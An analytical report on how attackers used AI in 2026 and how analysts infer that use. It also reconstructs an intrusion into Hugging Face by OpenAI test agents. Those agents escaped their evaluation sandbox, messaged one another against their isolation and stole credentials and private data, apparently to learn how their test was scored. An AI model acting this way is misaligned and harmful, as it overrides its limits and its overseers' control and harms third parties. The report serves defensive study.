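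Google has seen similar thefts. SecurityBrief describes a case from Google's September report in which an intruder got into a victim's cloud account, switched on its AI services and asked for more computing power to run AI workloads. CyberInsider reports that Google also found an exposed server whose operators were using agents to sort more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for AI services.

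Stolen keys make banning an account less effective. An attacker with a supply of them can move to the next one, and the provider has to separate the attacker's requests from a paying customer's. The activist's software switched between keys to get around bans.

### Targets and victims

The table sets the number of organisations each group targeted against the break-ins or thefts that Anthropic reports.

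| Group | Organisations targeted | Break-ins or thefts reported |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | More than 20 | Email from at least eight organisations, plus other thefts |
| GTG-50014 | No total | Several, including two software providers with many customers |
| GTG-10007 | About 50 | Three described |
| GTG-50029 | 42 | At least 14 |
| GTG-50020 | About 30 AI companies, plus earlier targets | One AI vendor and one earlier victim described |

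Only the activist's case allows even a rough estimate of the success rate, which is one in three. That is higher than the rate for GTG-1002, which had a "handful" of successes among roughly 30 targets, but a party's website may be much easier to break into than a large technology company. The amount stolen in the activist's case is uncertain, and Anthropic estimates it at 12 to 26 gigabytes.

"Targeted" can also mean very little, because the count of more than 20 organisations for GTG-20006 includes those that appeared in the attackers' planning and scouting as well as those in live operations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* nevertheless says that the campaign "hit" more than 20 government and defence organisations. The article also says that "two Chinese undergraduates" ran the search for zero-days, although Anthropic describes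 them as two members of a larger team.

Anthropic calls some of the ShinyHunters breaches confirmed and says it contacted victims, but it doesn't explain what it counted as confirmation. The thefts are still more believable than the zero-day count or the claim about car chargers, because stolen files sorted with Claude would leave direct evidence in Anthropic's records. A model's list of possible flaws needs testing, and a criminal's boast may be false.

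### Google's judgement from February to November

Anthropic's report covers eight months of activity on one company's models. Google's AI Threat Tracker came out in February, May, September and November and also draws on break-ins at other companies, so it is a better guide to how attackers' use of AI changed during the year.

In November 2025, Google called malware that uses a model while running "nascent". In February 2026, it wrote that attackers were beginning to show interest in building agents to help develop malware and tools, but it had mostly seen faster research and better phishing, plus some experimental malware. In a summary for general readers, Google (2026) said it hadn't observed the most persistent hacking groups attacking frontier models or AI products directly.

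By May, Google saw attackers shift from early experiments with generative models to "industrial-scale" use. This is compatible with Microsoft's finding in March that attackers were not yet using agents at large scale, because many attackers can use chatbots and coding tools without running agents. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it in a wide-scale attack, which Google may have prevented.

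The September edition, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, was about agents. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* quotes Google as saying that attackers had "moved beyond simple prompt-based LLM interactions". The edition's main example was the credential theft that agents helped a criminal group launch in under six hours. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* names the group as TeamPCP. The group gave a coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. The agents then ran the scans and handled errors as they came up. CyberInsider reports that the operation eventually obtained thousands of other organisations' credentials.

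Six hours is impressive for planning, building and launching such an operation, but there is no comparable figure for the same group working without AI. Google also said that the techniques were old and that what was new was how quickly and independently the agents combined them. TeamPCP was also experienced. Since March 2026 it had compromised widely used sources of open-source software, and it had written several malicious programs of its own.

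Google also reported that a China-linked espionage group had tried but not managed to build an agent that could study a target and decide what to do next. Other state groups were still using models in ways already seen in 2024. SecurityWeek lists profiling targets, translating deceptive messages and fixing code among the uses by Chinese and Iranian groups. ITPro quotes Google's John Hultquist as saying that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". His assumption is about how widely attackers use AI, and it is consistent with a great deal of routine use and a few ambitious agents.

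On 30 October Google and its Mandiant arm published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), advice for defenders facing what they called "machine-speed intrusions". The attackers were using agent frameworks designed for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and find the weak points. *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, the November edition, followed two weeks later.

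### The November threshold

Google's analysts found an exposed server with a system they named exploit_agent. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) explains that the system used several language models to compare popular web applications before and after each security update, which can reveal the flaw the update fixed. The system then wrote an exploit for the flaw and ran it automatically to try to reach organisations that hadn't installed the update.

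Data on the server indicated that the main targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Headlines refer to Russian-speaking hackers because comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state. Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes the operation as the first in which AI ran every stage of the intrusion without human involvement.

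Others describe it more narrowly. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote Google's report, told Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that it was the first case Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain access to organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, spoke only of an "attempted break-in", made without a person directing every step. Stolen data on the server shows that somebody had broken in somewhere, but it doesn't show that exploit_agent got in unaided, because the server also held separate scripts for guessing passwords and exploring a victim's network. Vanderlee's statement is better evidence that it did, since Google's analysts had studied the server.

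Google's November finding is a real advance in autonomy, but it doesn't establish that criminals have automated finding and exploiting zero-days. News reports present it as a reversal of September, when Google said it had seen no fully autonomous attacks in the wild. According to CyberInsider, Google said more specifically in September that it had not seen attackers run systems that both found and exploited zero-days from end to end. Exploit_agent worked on flaws that the software's makers had already found and fixed, which is easier because the system can use the update to locate the flaw. Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for zero-days, Riley reports. People also still had a part in the attack, since somebody set up the system, and Google's "Stage 5" label still allows for a human operator, Mancini reports.

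The same edition describes attacks on PaperCut, a maker of print management software. Attackers began exploiting two of its flaws in late August, before a fix existed. Security researchers then used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public, but this did little to protect customers who hadn't installed the fix. Four days after disclosure, another campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations. The security firm GreyNoise believes the campaign's operators also built their exploits with language models. In one network, they gained control of the central administrator's account within minutes.

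After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work and were probably AI-generated, according to Otto. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers had used in August, compared with a monthly average of about 11 earlier in 2026 and eight in 2025. AI may explain part of the rise, but the count doesn't separate zero-days found with AI from the rest, and one month is a short time to judge by.

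Google and Anthropic both found attackers using ready-made agent frameworks. Anthropic found that GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 had used publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI. Google saw another attacker use a system built on PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia between late August and early October, and found the framework CAIRN in an intrusion at an American aerospace organisation. The two companies work from different evidence, which makes the shared finding somewhat more credible. Google adds that unrestrained agents are noisy, which for now makes them easier to detect.

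### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. It doesn't define these three terms or give scores, but its examples suggest that speed is the time an attack takes, scale is the number of targets or the amount of data, and depth is how far the attacker gets into an unfamiliar system or subject.

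Speed is the easiest to document. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, and another breach took hours from first access to bulk theft. To measure uplift from these times, we would need to know how long the same attackers took before they had Claude. Anthropic doesn't report that, although ShinyHunters was already carrying out large thefts before these cases.

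An attack's scale can owe as much to ordinary software as to AI. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Conventional programs running on ten rented machines did the downloading and searching, and the search tool already existed. Claude's contribution may have been to help set up the system. The campaign against thirty AI companies is a better example of scale from AI, because agents had to adjust the attack slightly for each target.

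Depth may matter most, but it is the hardest to measure because investigators can describe the skills an attack required but can't easily put a number on them. Without AI, GTG-20006 would have needed somebody who could take apart the software of a drone's vision system, and the activist would have needed the skills to build a large search engine, or people who had them. The three measures also don't fully capture harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in some of its most serious cases, and that autonomy mainly makes attacks cheaper, faster and more numerous.

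### Do attackers still need skill?

Anthropic's boldest conclusion is that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." It argues that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, and that states and criminals now differ mainly in intent.

This combines two claims, that attackers need fewer people and that they need less knowledge. The cases support the first well. One person ran the activist's campaign and built its search engine, and small groups handled dozens of targets at once. The evidence that attackers need less knowledge is much thinner.

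Most of the attackers had experience or training. GTG-20006 appears to belong to a state intelligence operation, GTG-50020 had robbed other industries before, and the ShinyHunters affiliates worked within an established criminal collective. One of the students had worked at a security company and applied for a job in offensive hacking. The activist, who worked alone, seems the most likely to have been unskilled, but Anthropic doesn't describe the activist's background, and the activist could be a professional programmer.

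Some evidence points the other way. Operators who don't understand the systems they rob are relying on the model's knowledge instead of their own. One ShinyHunters affiliate also made elementary mistakes, such as exposing the address of a server used in the attacks, though someone careless about getting caught may still be able to break in. Free agent frameworks give a newcomer much of what GTG-1002's operators had to build for themselves in 2025.

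The choice of cases limits what they can show about beginners. Suppose 1,000 beginners tried to attack companies with Claude and five succeeded. A report on the most notable cases might describe those five, and it would look the same if only ten had tried, even though the success rate would be 50 percent instead of 0.5 percent. Notable cases can prove that something is possible, but Anthropic would have to count the failures too to learn how much AI helps a typical beginner.

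The attacks were sophisticated in their size, speed and organisation. Anthropic says that none of the operations relied on an entirely new technique, and that the attackers got in through familiar means such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment. Costello told Information Age that well-resourced state groups still had an "edge" in long, targeted operations, while AI made it cheaper for small criminal groups to do work that might once have required a specialist. His view fits the published cases better than the idea that only intent now separates state groups from criminal ones.

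Anthropic warns that investigators can no longer rely on skilful work as a sign of state involvement, as they often have. The warning also applies to Anthropic's own case for linking GTG-20006 to the Russian state, which rests partly on how the group operated. AI assistance could explain the group's methods more easily than its choice of targets, which ranged from Ukrainian officials to drone suppliers.

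## Inferring AI use from code and malware

Anthropic could read what GTG-1002's operators asked Claude to do, but an analyst at a security firm usually has only a malicious program, perhaps some network traffic, and a few facts about where the program turned up. The analyst must judge from these whether the attacker used AI, and for what. The analyst can be confident that AI was involved if the malware contacts a model while running, but much less so if the code merely looks as though a model wrote it.

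### Signs of AI, from strongest to weakest

The best evidence of AI use is a call to a model that analysts can observe. The Slovak security firm ESET examined an Android program it named PromptSpy (PROMPTSPY in Google's reports) and captured its messages to Gemini along with Gemini's replies. Analysts can tell from such traffic which model the program uses and what the model contributes, without having to judge the style of the code. A person may still have written all the rest of the program.

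Prompts, model names and access keys stored in a program are good evidence that the developer meant the program to use a model, but the feature may be unfinished or may never have run outside a test. Analysts also need to check which model the text is for. The text in FRUITSHELL, for example, is aimed at models that defenders use. A stored prompt can also look innocent. Google thought the prompts in HONESTCUE, another malware family, were unlikely to seem malicious to anyone who didn't know what they were part of.

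Some AI services leave identifiable traces in their output. In November 2025 Google found COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange. Google concluded that the makers had probably used Lovable, a service that builds websites from written descriptions, because the code contained a component with Lovable's name and loaded images from Lovable's servers. This evidence is fairly specific. Google also cited the site's complex structure and wordy log messages, which are much less specific because many human programmers produce both.

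Coding style is the weakest sign of AI use. Models tend to write textbook-style code, with comments explaining each step, full help menus and tidy formatting. Criminals who don't intend anyone else to read their code have little reason to include these. But some people also write this way, and attackers copy a lot of code from others. Microsoft based its finding that AI helped write the OtterCookie malware partly on this kind of evidence.

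The available evidence also depends on who is investigating. Google can compare malware that calls Gemini with its own usage records, but if malware calls an open-weight model on the attacker's own server, the program may be the only evidence.

### The criminal zero-day of May 2026

The best-known inference from code style is Google's judgement, in May 2026, that criminals had developed a zero-day exploit with AI. Several well-known criminal groups were planning to use it in a joint attack. The exploit was a Python script that worked against a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool, which Google did not name.

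The script bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password. The attacker still needed a valid username and password. According to Google, the flaw arose because a developer had hard-coded an assumption about trust that contradicted the program's own rule about the second check. This was a logic error, since nothing crashed and each part of the code appeared to work.

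Google gave several reasons for thinking a model had helped write the script. It was full of explanatory notes like those in teaching material, and it had detailed help menus, a neat textbook layout and a made-up severity score. Security organisations rate flaws from 0 to 10 on a standard scale called CVSS, normally when they publish the details, and nobody had yet published this flaw. A person could have calculated or invented a score, but it's hard to see why a criminal would put one in an attack script. Language models often fill in details that a type of document usually includes, whether or not they have the correct information.

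Google had "high confidence" that the attackers had used a model, based on the "structure and content" of the exploits, but it didn't give a probability. It presented the traces of AI use as examples, so its analysts may have had other evidence too.

Google wrote that it did not believe the attackers had used Gemini, but gave no grounds. It could check this against its own usage records. O'Brien (2026), in *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*, reports that Google also thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos an unlikely source. Google can't search Anthropic's records, but Anthropic had announced Mythos only a month earlier and was restricting it to a small group of trusted organisations. Many other models remain possible, including open-weight ones, and the published traces would fit most of them. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working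 zero-day exploit* (2026) presented Google's belief that the attackers had not used Gemini as fact.

The accounts also differ on what stopped the attack. Google wrote that finding the exploit early "may have prevented its use", while O'Brien reports that the company disrupted the operation before it did any damage. SiliconANGLE adds that the criminals made mistakes in implementing the exploit, which probably hindered them. If so, the attack might have failed even without Google. O'Brien reports that Google had no evidence of a link to a hostile government.

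### Did AI write the script, build the attack or find the flaw?

Google judged that a model had supported "the discovery and weaponization" of the flaw. Discovery and weaponization are separate claims, and both depend on a simpler one, that a model wrote the script. The published traces support some of these three claims better than others.

Finding a made-up score, teaching notes and a textbook layout in the same short script is good evidence for the simplest claim, that a model wrote or at least rewrote the script.

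The script carries out the bypass, so it also gives some support to the claim that AI turned the flaw into an attack. But a criminal may have worked out the method, and even written a rough version, before asking a model for a cleaner one. The flaw may also have been easy to exploit once known, as mistakes in a program's logic often are, whereas flaws in how a program handles memory can take weeks of work. If so, a model that only wrote the script saved the attackers little effort.

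Finding the flaw would have been the valuable part, and the traces in the script are almost no evidence of whether a model found it. If a person had found the flaw by reading the tool's public source code, then described it to a chatbot and asked for a script, the result could have the same notes, help menus and false score as a script from a model that had found the flaw itself.

Google's case for AI discovery rests more on the type of flaw, which the usual automated methods are poor at finding. Fuzzers run a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, and static analysis tools search the code for known dangerous patterns. Both may miss a flaw when the code runs as written but the developer's logic was wrong. Google argues that frontier models are good at catching such mistakes because they can infer what the developer intended and identify where the code departs from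 it.

That argument shows only that a model could have found the flaw. People also find logic errors by reading code, and anyone could read this tool's code because it was open source. Google also concedes that frontier models struggle with the complicated permission rules in large companies' software. It may have had unpublished evidence of how the attackers searched, such as their notes. Without such evidence, "AI found the flaw" is only a reasonable suspicion. O'Brien states it more firmly, reporting that Google found evidence for it in the traces the hackers left.

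Google's later figures are also a reason for caution about how much attackers in general use AI to discover flaws. Greig (2026), writing for The Record, reports that attackers exploited 141 different flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. Google attributed the increase to the rapid use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Its researchers suggested that AI might be easier for attackers to use on flaws already disclosed, as in the exploit_agent case.

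### How much a stylistic trace is worth

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Here "AI" means that the attacker used a model to write a script, and "trace" means that the script has the textbook style:

P(AI | trace) = P(trace | AI) × P(AI) ÷ [P(trace | AI) × P(AI) + P(trace | no AI) × P(no AI)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(trace | AI), for example, is the probability of finding the trace in a script if the attacker used a model. The result depends on how common AI use is overall and on how often the trace appears in scripts written without AI.

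In an invented example, attackers used a model for 200 of 1,000 attack scripts, and 60 percent of those, or 120, have the trace. Of the other 800, only 3 percent, or 24, have it, because a few people write that way. An analyst who picks up a script with the trace can be 83 percent sure that the attacker used a model, since attackers used one for 120 of the 144 scripts that have it.

If ordinary programmers start using AI for much of their work, the code they publish will often contain the same kind of comments, and attackers who never use a model will copy that code into their scripts. The trace might then appear in 30 percent of the scripts made without a model, which is 240 of the 800. An analyst who finds the trace could then be only 33 percent sure that a model was used, because only 120 of the 360 scripts with the trace were made with one.

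Attackers will probably start using AI too. The last row of the table covers the hypothetical case where they use it for 60 percent of their scripts.

| Situation | Scripts made with AI | Trace appears without AI | Probability of AI, given the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few programmers use AI | 20% | 3% | 83% |
| Many programmers use AI | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Many programmers and attackers use AI | 60% | 30% | 75% |

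In the last row, the analyst would have put the probability of AI use at 60 percent before opening the file. The trace raises that to 75 percent, an increase of 15 percentage points, compared with 63 in the top row. The analyst in the last row is mostly relying on an assumption about how many attackers use AI, so the finding can't then serve as evidence of how many do.

If every attacker had a model write the final script, the trace would be just as common when a human found the flaw as when an AI did, so it would not help an analyst tell which one found it.

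Several traces of AI use aren't necessarily much stronger evidence than one. If three stylistic traces were each five times as common in scripts made with AI as in those made without, and were independent, finding all three would multiply the odds by 125 and raise an analyst's estimate of the probability of AI use from 20 percent to 97 percent. But somebody who writes long explanatory notes probably writes full help menus too. If the three traces always appeared together, they would count as one, and the estimate would rise only to 56 percent. The false severity score in Google's case is more useful than another help menu would have been, because a tidy human programmer is no more likely than an untidy one to make up a score.

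A lack of AI traces is also poor evidence that AI wasn't used. *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, observes that Google recognised AI use in this exploit because the signs were so obvious. Analysts would probably miss it in a plainer script from the same model. SiliconANGLE quotes Google's John Hultquist saying that for every zero-day Google can trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there." That may well be true, but nobody can estimate the number from the cases Google has traced.

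### Malware that calls a model and malware with AI-written filler

Four malware families in Google's 2026 reports involve AI in two different ways. PROMPTSPY and HONESTCUE query a model while they run. A model seems to have written part of the code for CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, but neither needs a model to run.

| Malware | What the model contributes | Evidence of AI | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
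| PROMPTSPY | Instructions for operating the phone's screen | Captured exchange with Gemini | Samples and a likely distribution site |
| HONESTCUE | Code for the next stage of the attack | Calls to Gemini and stored prompts | Samples from a single uploader |
| CANFAIL | Filler code | Comments describing code as unused | Intrusions aimed at Ukrainian organisations |
| LONGSTREAM | Filler code | Large amounts of coherent but pointless code | Intrusions aimed at Ukrainian organisations |

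PROMPTSPY gives its operators remote control of a phone. It uses Gemini for a smaller job, keeping itself in the phone's list of recent apps so that the phone doesn't close it. The steps for this vary between phones, so a fixed script that works on one may fail on another. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the screen, carries out the taps Gemini returns and sends back the result, repeating this until Gemini's output indicates that the job is done.

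ESET also found an earlier version of the malware, which it called VNCSpy, that already had the remote control but not the Gemini feature. Analysts judging uplift can rarely compare nearly the same malware with and without AI. Going by this comparison, AI helped the malware stay open on a wider range of phones, but the most harmful functions were there before. ESET didn't measure how often the Gemini feature succeeded.

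ESET and Google disagree about what PROMPTSPY was designed to use Gemini for. ESET reported in February 2026 that the developers had hard-coded the model and the prompt. In May, Google pointed out that the program adds the goal to the prompt in a separate step, and inferred that the developers wanted Gemini to handle other tasks too. Google called PROMPTSPY a sign of a shift toward "autonomous attack orchestration". Google may be right about the developers' plans, but the only use of Gemini that ESET describes is keeping the malware pinned in the recent apps list.

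HONESTCUE requests source code from Gemini, then compiles and runs it to fetch another malicious program. Google first saw it in September 2025. One user had uploaded many samples, each slightly different from the last, to VirusTotal, a website that checks files against many antivirus programs. Google took this to be one person or a small group testing a proof of concept, and didn't connect it to any group it knew. Google has described HONESTCUE inconsistently. In February, it contrasted HONESTCUE with PROMPTFLUX, which uses a model to rewrite itself, but in May it described HONESTCUE as modifying itself too.

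The evidence of AI in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM is less direct. Google found both in intrusions against Ukrainian organisations, and it links those intrusions to Russia. Both contain a lot of code that does nothing useful, apparently to hide the functional code. In CANFAIL, comments mark certain blocks as unused. Google infers that the attacker asked a model for filler and the model labelled it. This is plausible, since a person trying to hide code would be unlikely to label the filler. In LONGSTREAM, Google counted 32 checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time.

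A harmless check repeated 32 times is weak evidence of AI use, because malware developers padded their programs long before language models existed and a simple program can produce the repetition. Google has a better case when it points to the coherence of LONGSTREAM's filler, which resembles real administrative code. CANFAIL's comments are stronger evidence still. Even if Google is right about both programs, AI only made the malware easier to disguise, and a model made none of the decisions during these attacks.

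Among these four families, the evidence of AI is strongest for the malware with the least evidence of use in attacks. PROMPTSTEAL, the malware that APT28 used against Ukraine in 2025, is one of the few cases with good evidence of both.

### The PromptLock mistake

In late August 2025, ESET (2025) announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, and named it PromptLock. ESET's researchers had found versions for Windows and Linux on VirusTotal. The program contained fixed prompts, which it sent to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model wrote short scripts, which the program ran to search a computer's files, copy some of them out and encrypt them. ESET thought the developers had also planned a feature to destroy files but hadn't finished it.

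ESET said from the beginning that it hadn't seen PromptLock in actual attacks and considered it a proof of concept or a work in progress. Its press release said the same, but added that the threat was "very real". Some coverage left out the caveat. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* says ESET announced a discovery "in the wild", and iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* says ESET thought the files were working ransomware by malicious developers.

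The developers were researchers at New York University. Md Raz, a doctoral student and the lead author of their paper, told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal during final testing (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*). According to iTnews, the team hadn't clearly marked the files as academic work. ESET knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded them.

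Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built the prototype described in *Ransomware 3.0* to test whether a model could run a ransomware attack on a computer without a person directing it. They used open-weight models because anyone with ordinary hardware can run them, and because providers of hosted models block such requests and suspend the accounts behind them. They tested gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b on a personal computer, a company server and a small industrial controller, with ten sets of files for each. Each set had a few hundred files, 10 of them sensitive.

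Both models listed nearly all the files. The smaller model identified 63 percent of the sensitive ones on average, and the larger model 69 percent. Both did much worse on the controller, where the important files were mostly settings rather than private information. The larger model often refused to extract the contents of the sensitive files. It succeeded at that step in only 10 to 40 percent of runs, depending on the machine, compared with 90 to 100 percent for the smaller model.

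These tests began with the attacker already on the machine, which skipped the hardest parts of many real attacks. They also left out gaining administrator rights, spreading to other computers and avoiding security software. The researchers set the order of the tasks and wrote the prompts. NYU Tandon's summary, *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, says that the prototype demonstrated complete attacks "without requiring coding knowledge". That might be true for someone who could download the finished program, but the researchers needed coding knowledge to build it.

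ESET added a correction to its post on 3 September, after hearing from the researchers. NYU Tandon says ESET learned of the samples' origin two days after its announcement, so ESET may have known for a few days before it published the correction. ESET said that the researchers' prototype "closely resembles" the samples and that this supported its view that PromptLock was a proof of concept. It maintained that its findings remained valid and that the samples were "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware".

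ESET correctly identified the prompts, the model and the unfinished state of the program. The prototype is also ransomware in the sense that it can encrypt files and write a ransom note. But most readers would take a "first known case" of ransomware to mean that a criminal had made it, and ESET couldn't determine that from the code. Raz wasn't upset by the mix-up. He told CyberScoop that the coverage spread so widely because reports presented the program as being in the wild.

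### Code that exists and code used against victims

Finding malware on VirusTotal shows only that someone had the file. That person might be a victim, an investigator cleaning up after an attack, or the developer testing whether antivirus programs detect it. Multiple samples don't prove that the malware was used in an attack either. HONESTCUE's many samples appear to come from one person's testing, and ESET lists seven for PromptLock, which came from a university.

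Evidence that malware was used has to come from outside its code, such as from a victim's computer, an email that delivered it or a security firm's records from its customers' devices. ESET hadn't seen PROMPTSPY on any customer's device, and said it might be only a proof of concept. But it had found a website that probably distributed the malware, a page imitating a bank, and a related malicious app signed with the same developer's certificate. A laboratory test wouldn't need these, so the developers very likely meant to infect people in Argentina, whom the fake pages seemed to target. It is unknown whether they succeeded, because ESET's records cover only its own customers and the websites were already offline when it looked.

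An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, put PromptLock and PROMPTSPY in different categories. Its entry on *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) classifies PromptLock as a "hazard", meaning a credible risk of harm, because nobody had used it maliciously. Its entry on *Android Malware 'PromptSpy' Uses Google's Gemini AI for Persistence and Remote Access* (2026), which includes an AI-generated summary, states that the malware "leads directly to harm" but also notes that there is little evidence anyone had deployed it. This second entry describes what PROMPTSPY would do to a victim as though it had already happened. A count of attacks that included such entries would contain a case with no known victims.

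## Evidence from the victim's side: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

A victim's logs can often show details that malware analysts and AI providers have to guess, such as how far an attacker got and how many attempts failed. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, published an unusually full record of such details after AI agents broke into its production systems (the live systems that serve its users) in July 2026. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, so outsiders can compare Hugging Face's reconstruction with OpenAI's records.

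### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The company had told law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists. It didn't know which model the intruder had used, but suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

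Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents ran on its models. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. They escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

### What Hugging Face reconstructed

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The count includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the real total may be higher. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

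| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Scouting |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking into production systems and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July. More than a quarter of the recovered actions therefore came before the agents got in, a stage victims normally see very little of. Hugging Face knows about these actions because its staff, while fighting the intrusion, retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had taken over as a base. Hugging Face then matched the commands in those logs with its own platform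 records. Where the two agree, the evidence is much stronger than either would be alone.

The agents had encoded much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen credentials, according to noze. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to decode the rest after hosted models refused much of the work.

Most of the 17,600 actions failed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying they "went nowhere", although together they gradually opened a path for the agents. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes the same pattern in files the agents had left in public. The agents repeated an attack on six copies of the same program within six minutes and got identical results. They also rebuilt tools they already had and guessed at file names they could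 have looked up.

The agents succeeded partly because they could keep trying after thousands of failed steps, when a person would probably have given up or chosen an easier target. HiddenLayer concludes that defenders can no longer count on attackers to limit their effort. The total number of actions is also a poor measure of skill because it includes these failures, and a less capable set of agents might have needed 50,000 actions to get equally far.

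Hugging Face's records also showed what the agents hadn't done. According to noze, records of network traffic ruled out bulk copying from an internal database that the agents had read. Adrien Carreira, one of the report's writers, told Forlini that whenever the agents sent the cloud service a destructive command, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

Hugging Face had the records but did not understand them in time. Its first announcement credited AI-assisted monitoring with flagging the break-in. According to noze, the later timeline showed that several security systems had raised alerts during the attack, but nobody had given them enough priority or connected them.

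### How far the agents got

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the most detailed account of the access the company's agents gained. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one production machine. They gained administrator-level access to one connected group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on a single server to having high-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

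Hugging Face reported much less than this on 16 July, when it mentioned some internal datasets and "several credentials". The credentials turned out to include some for its internal network, cloud services, code repositories and staff messaging system. Hugging Face had written that it was still assessing the damage, so the early account was incomplete rather than misleading. But a database entry written that week and never updated would badly understate the incident.

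The damage to customers was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and some records of searches. The datasets all appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym.

The two companies' accounts differ slightly on Hugging Face's source code. According to noze, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents could have changed the code but found no unauthorised changes. OpenAI reports that the agents did modify a private repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never became part of the product. Both could be right if Hugging Face was describing what remained after the proposal was closed and its branch deleted.

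### What the victim couldn't see

After the intrusion, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's internal records with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They belonged to a group of roughly 1,200 that had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The attacking agents shared tools and stolen credentials, and they looked like a single intruder to Hugging Face, which had written of "an agent" before METR's investigation.

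By 27 July, Hugging Face knew who owned the agents and which datasets they had taken, and it concluded that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, thought this was only partly right. Many agents had already worked out the answers but expected the scoring program to reject those answers because of how they had been obtained. According to METR, the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They were mistaken about the scoring, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that their efforts did not improve their results.

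The mistake about motive was minor here. It could matter more in a criminal case, where investigators might use the choice of stolen files to infer who ordered the theft.

### Five days with the wrong explanation

On 16 July, Hugging Face recognised that agents had carried out the attack and noticed that their software resembled a framework for security research. But it assumed that somebody had directed the agents to attack it. As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the intrusion as a step beyond earlier attacks in which AI had written code or phishing emails.

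The agents' behaviour gave little reason to doubt that assumption. They stole credentials, spread through the network, disguised their traffic and copied private data, as a spy or an extortionist would. Much of the attack took place over a weekend because OpenAI had restarted its tests on 7 July, but attackers often choose weekends anyway, when fewer staff are at work. Even the research-style framework was ambiguous, because criminals use such frameworks too.

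HiddenLayer knew by then that the agents were OpenAI's, but still found nothing to distinguish their tools from those of an attacker with much broader aims. The quality of the tools did not indicate who was responsible either, since some of the encryption was competent while other programs from the same day were crude. An analyst might have suspected a state from the best files alone, or an amateur from the worst.

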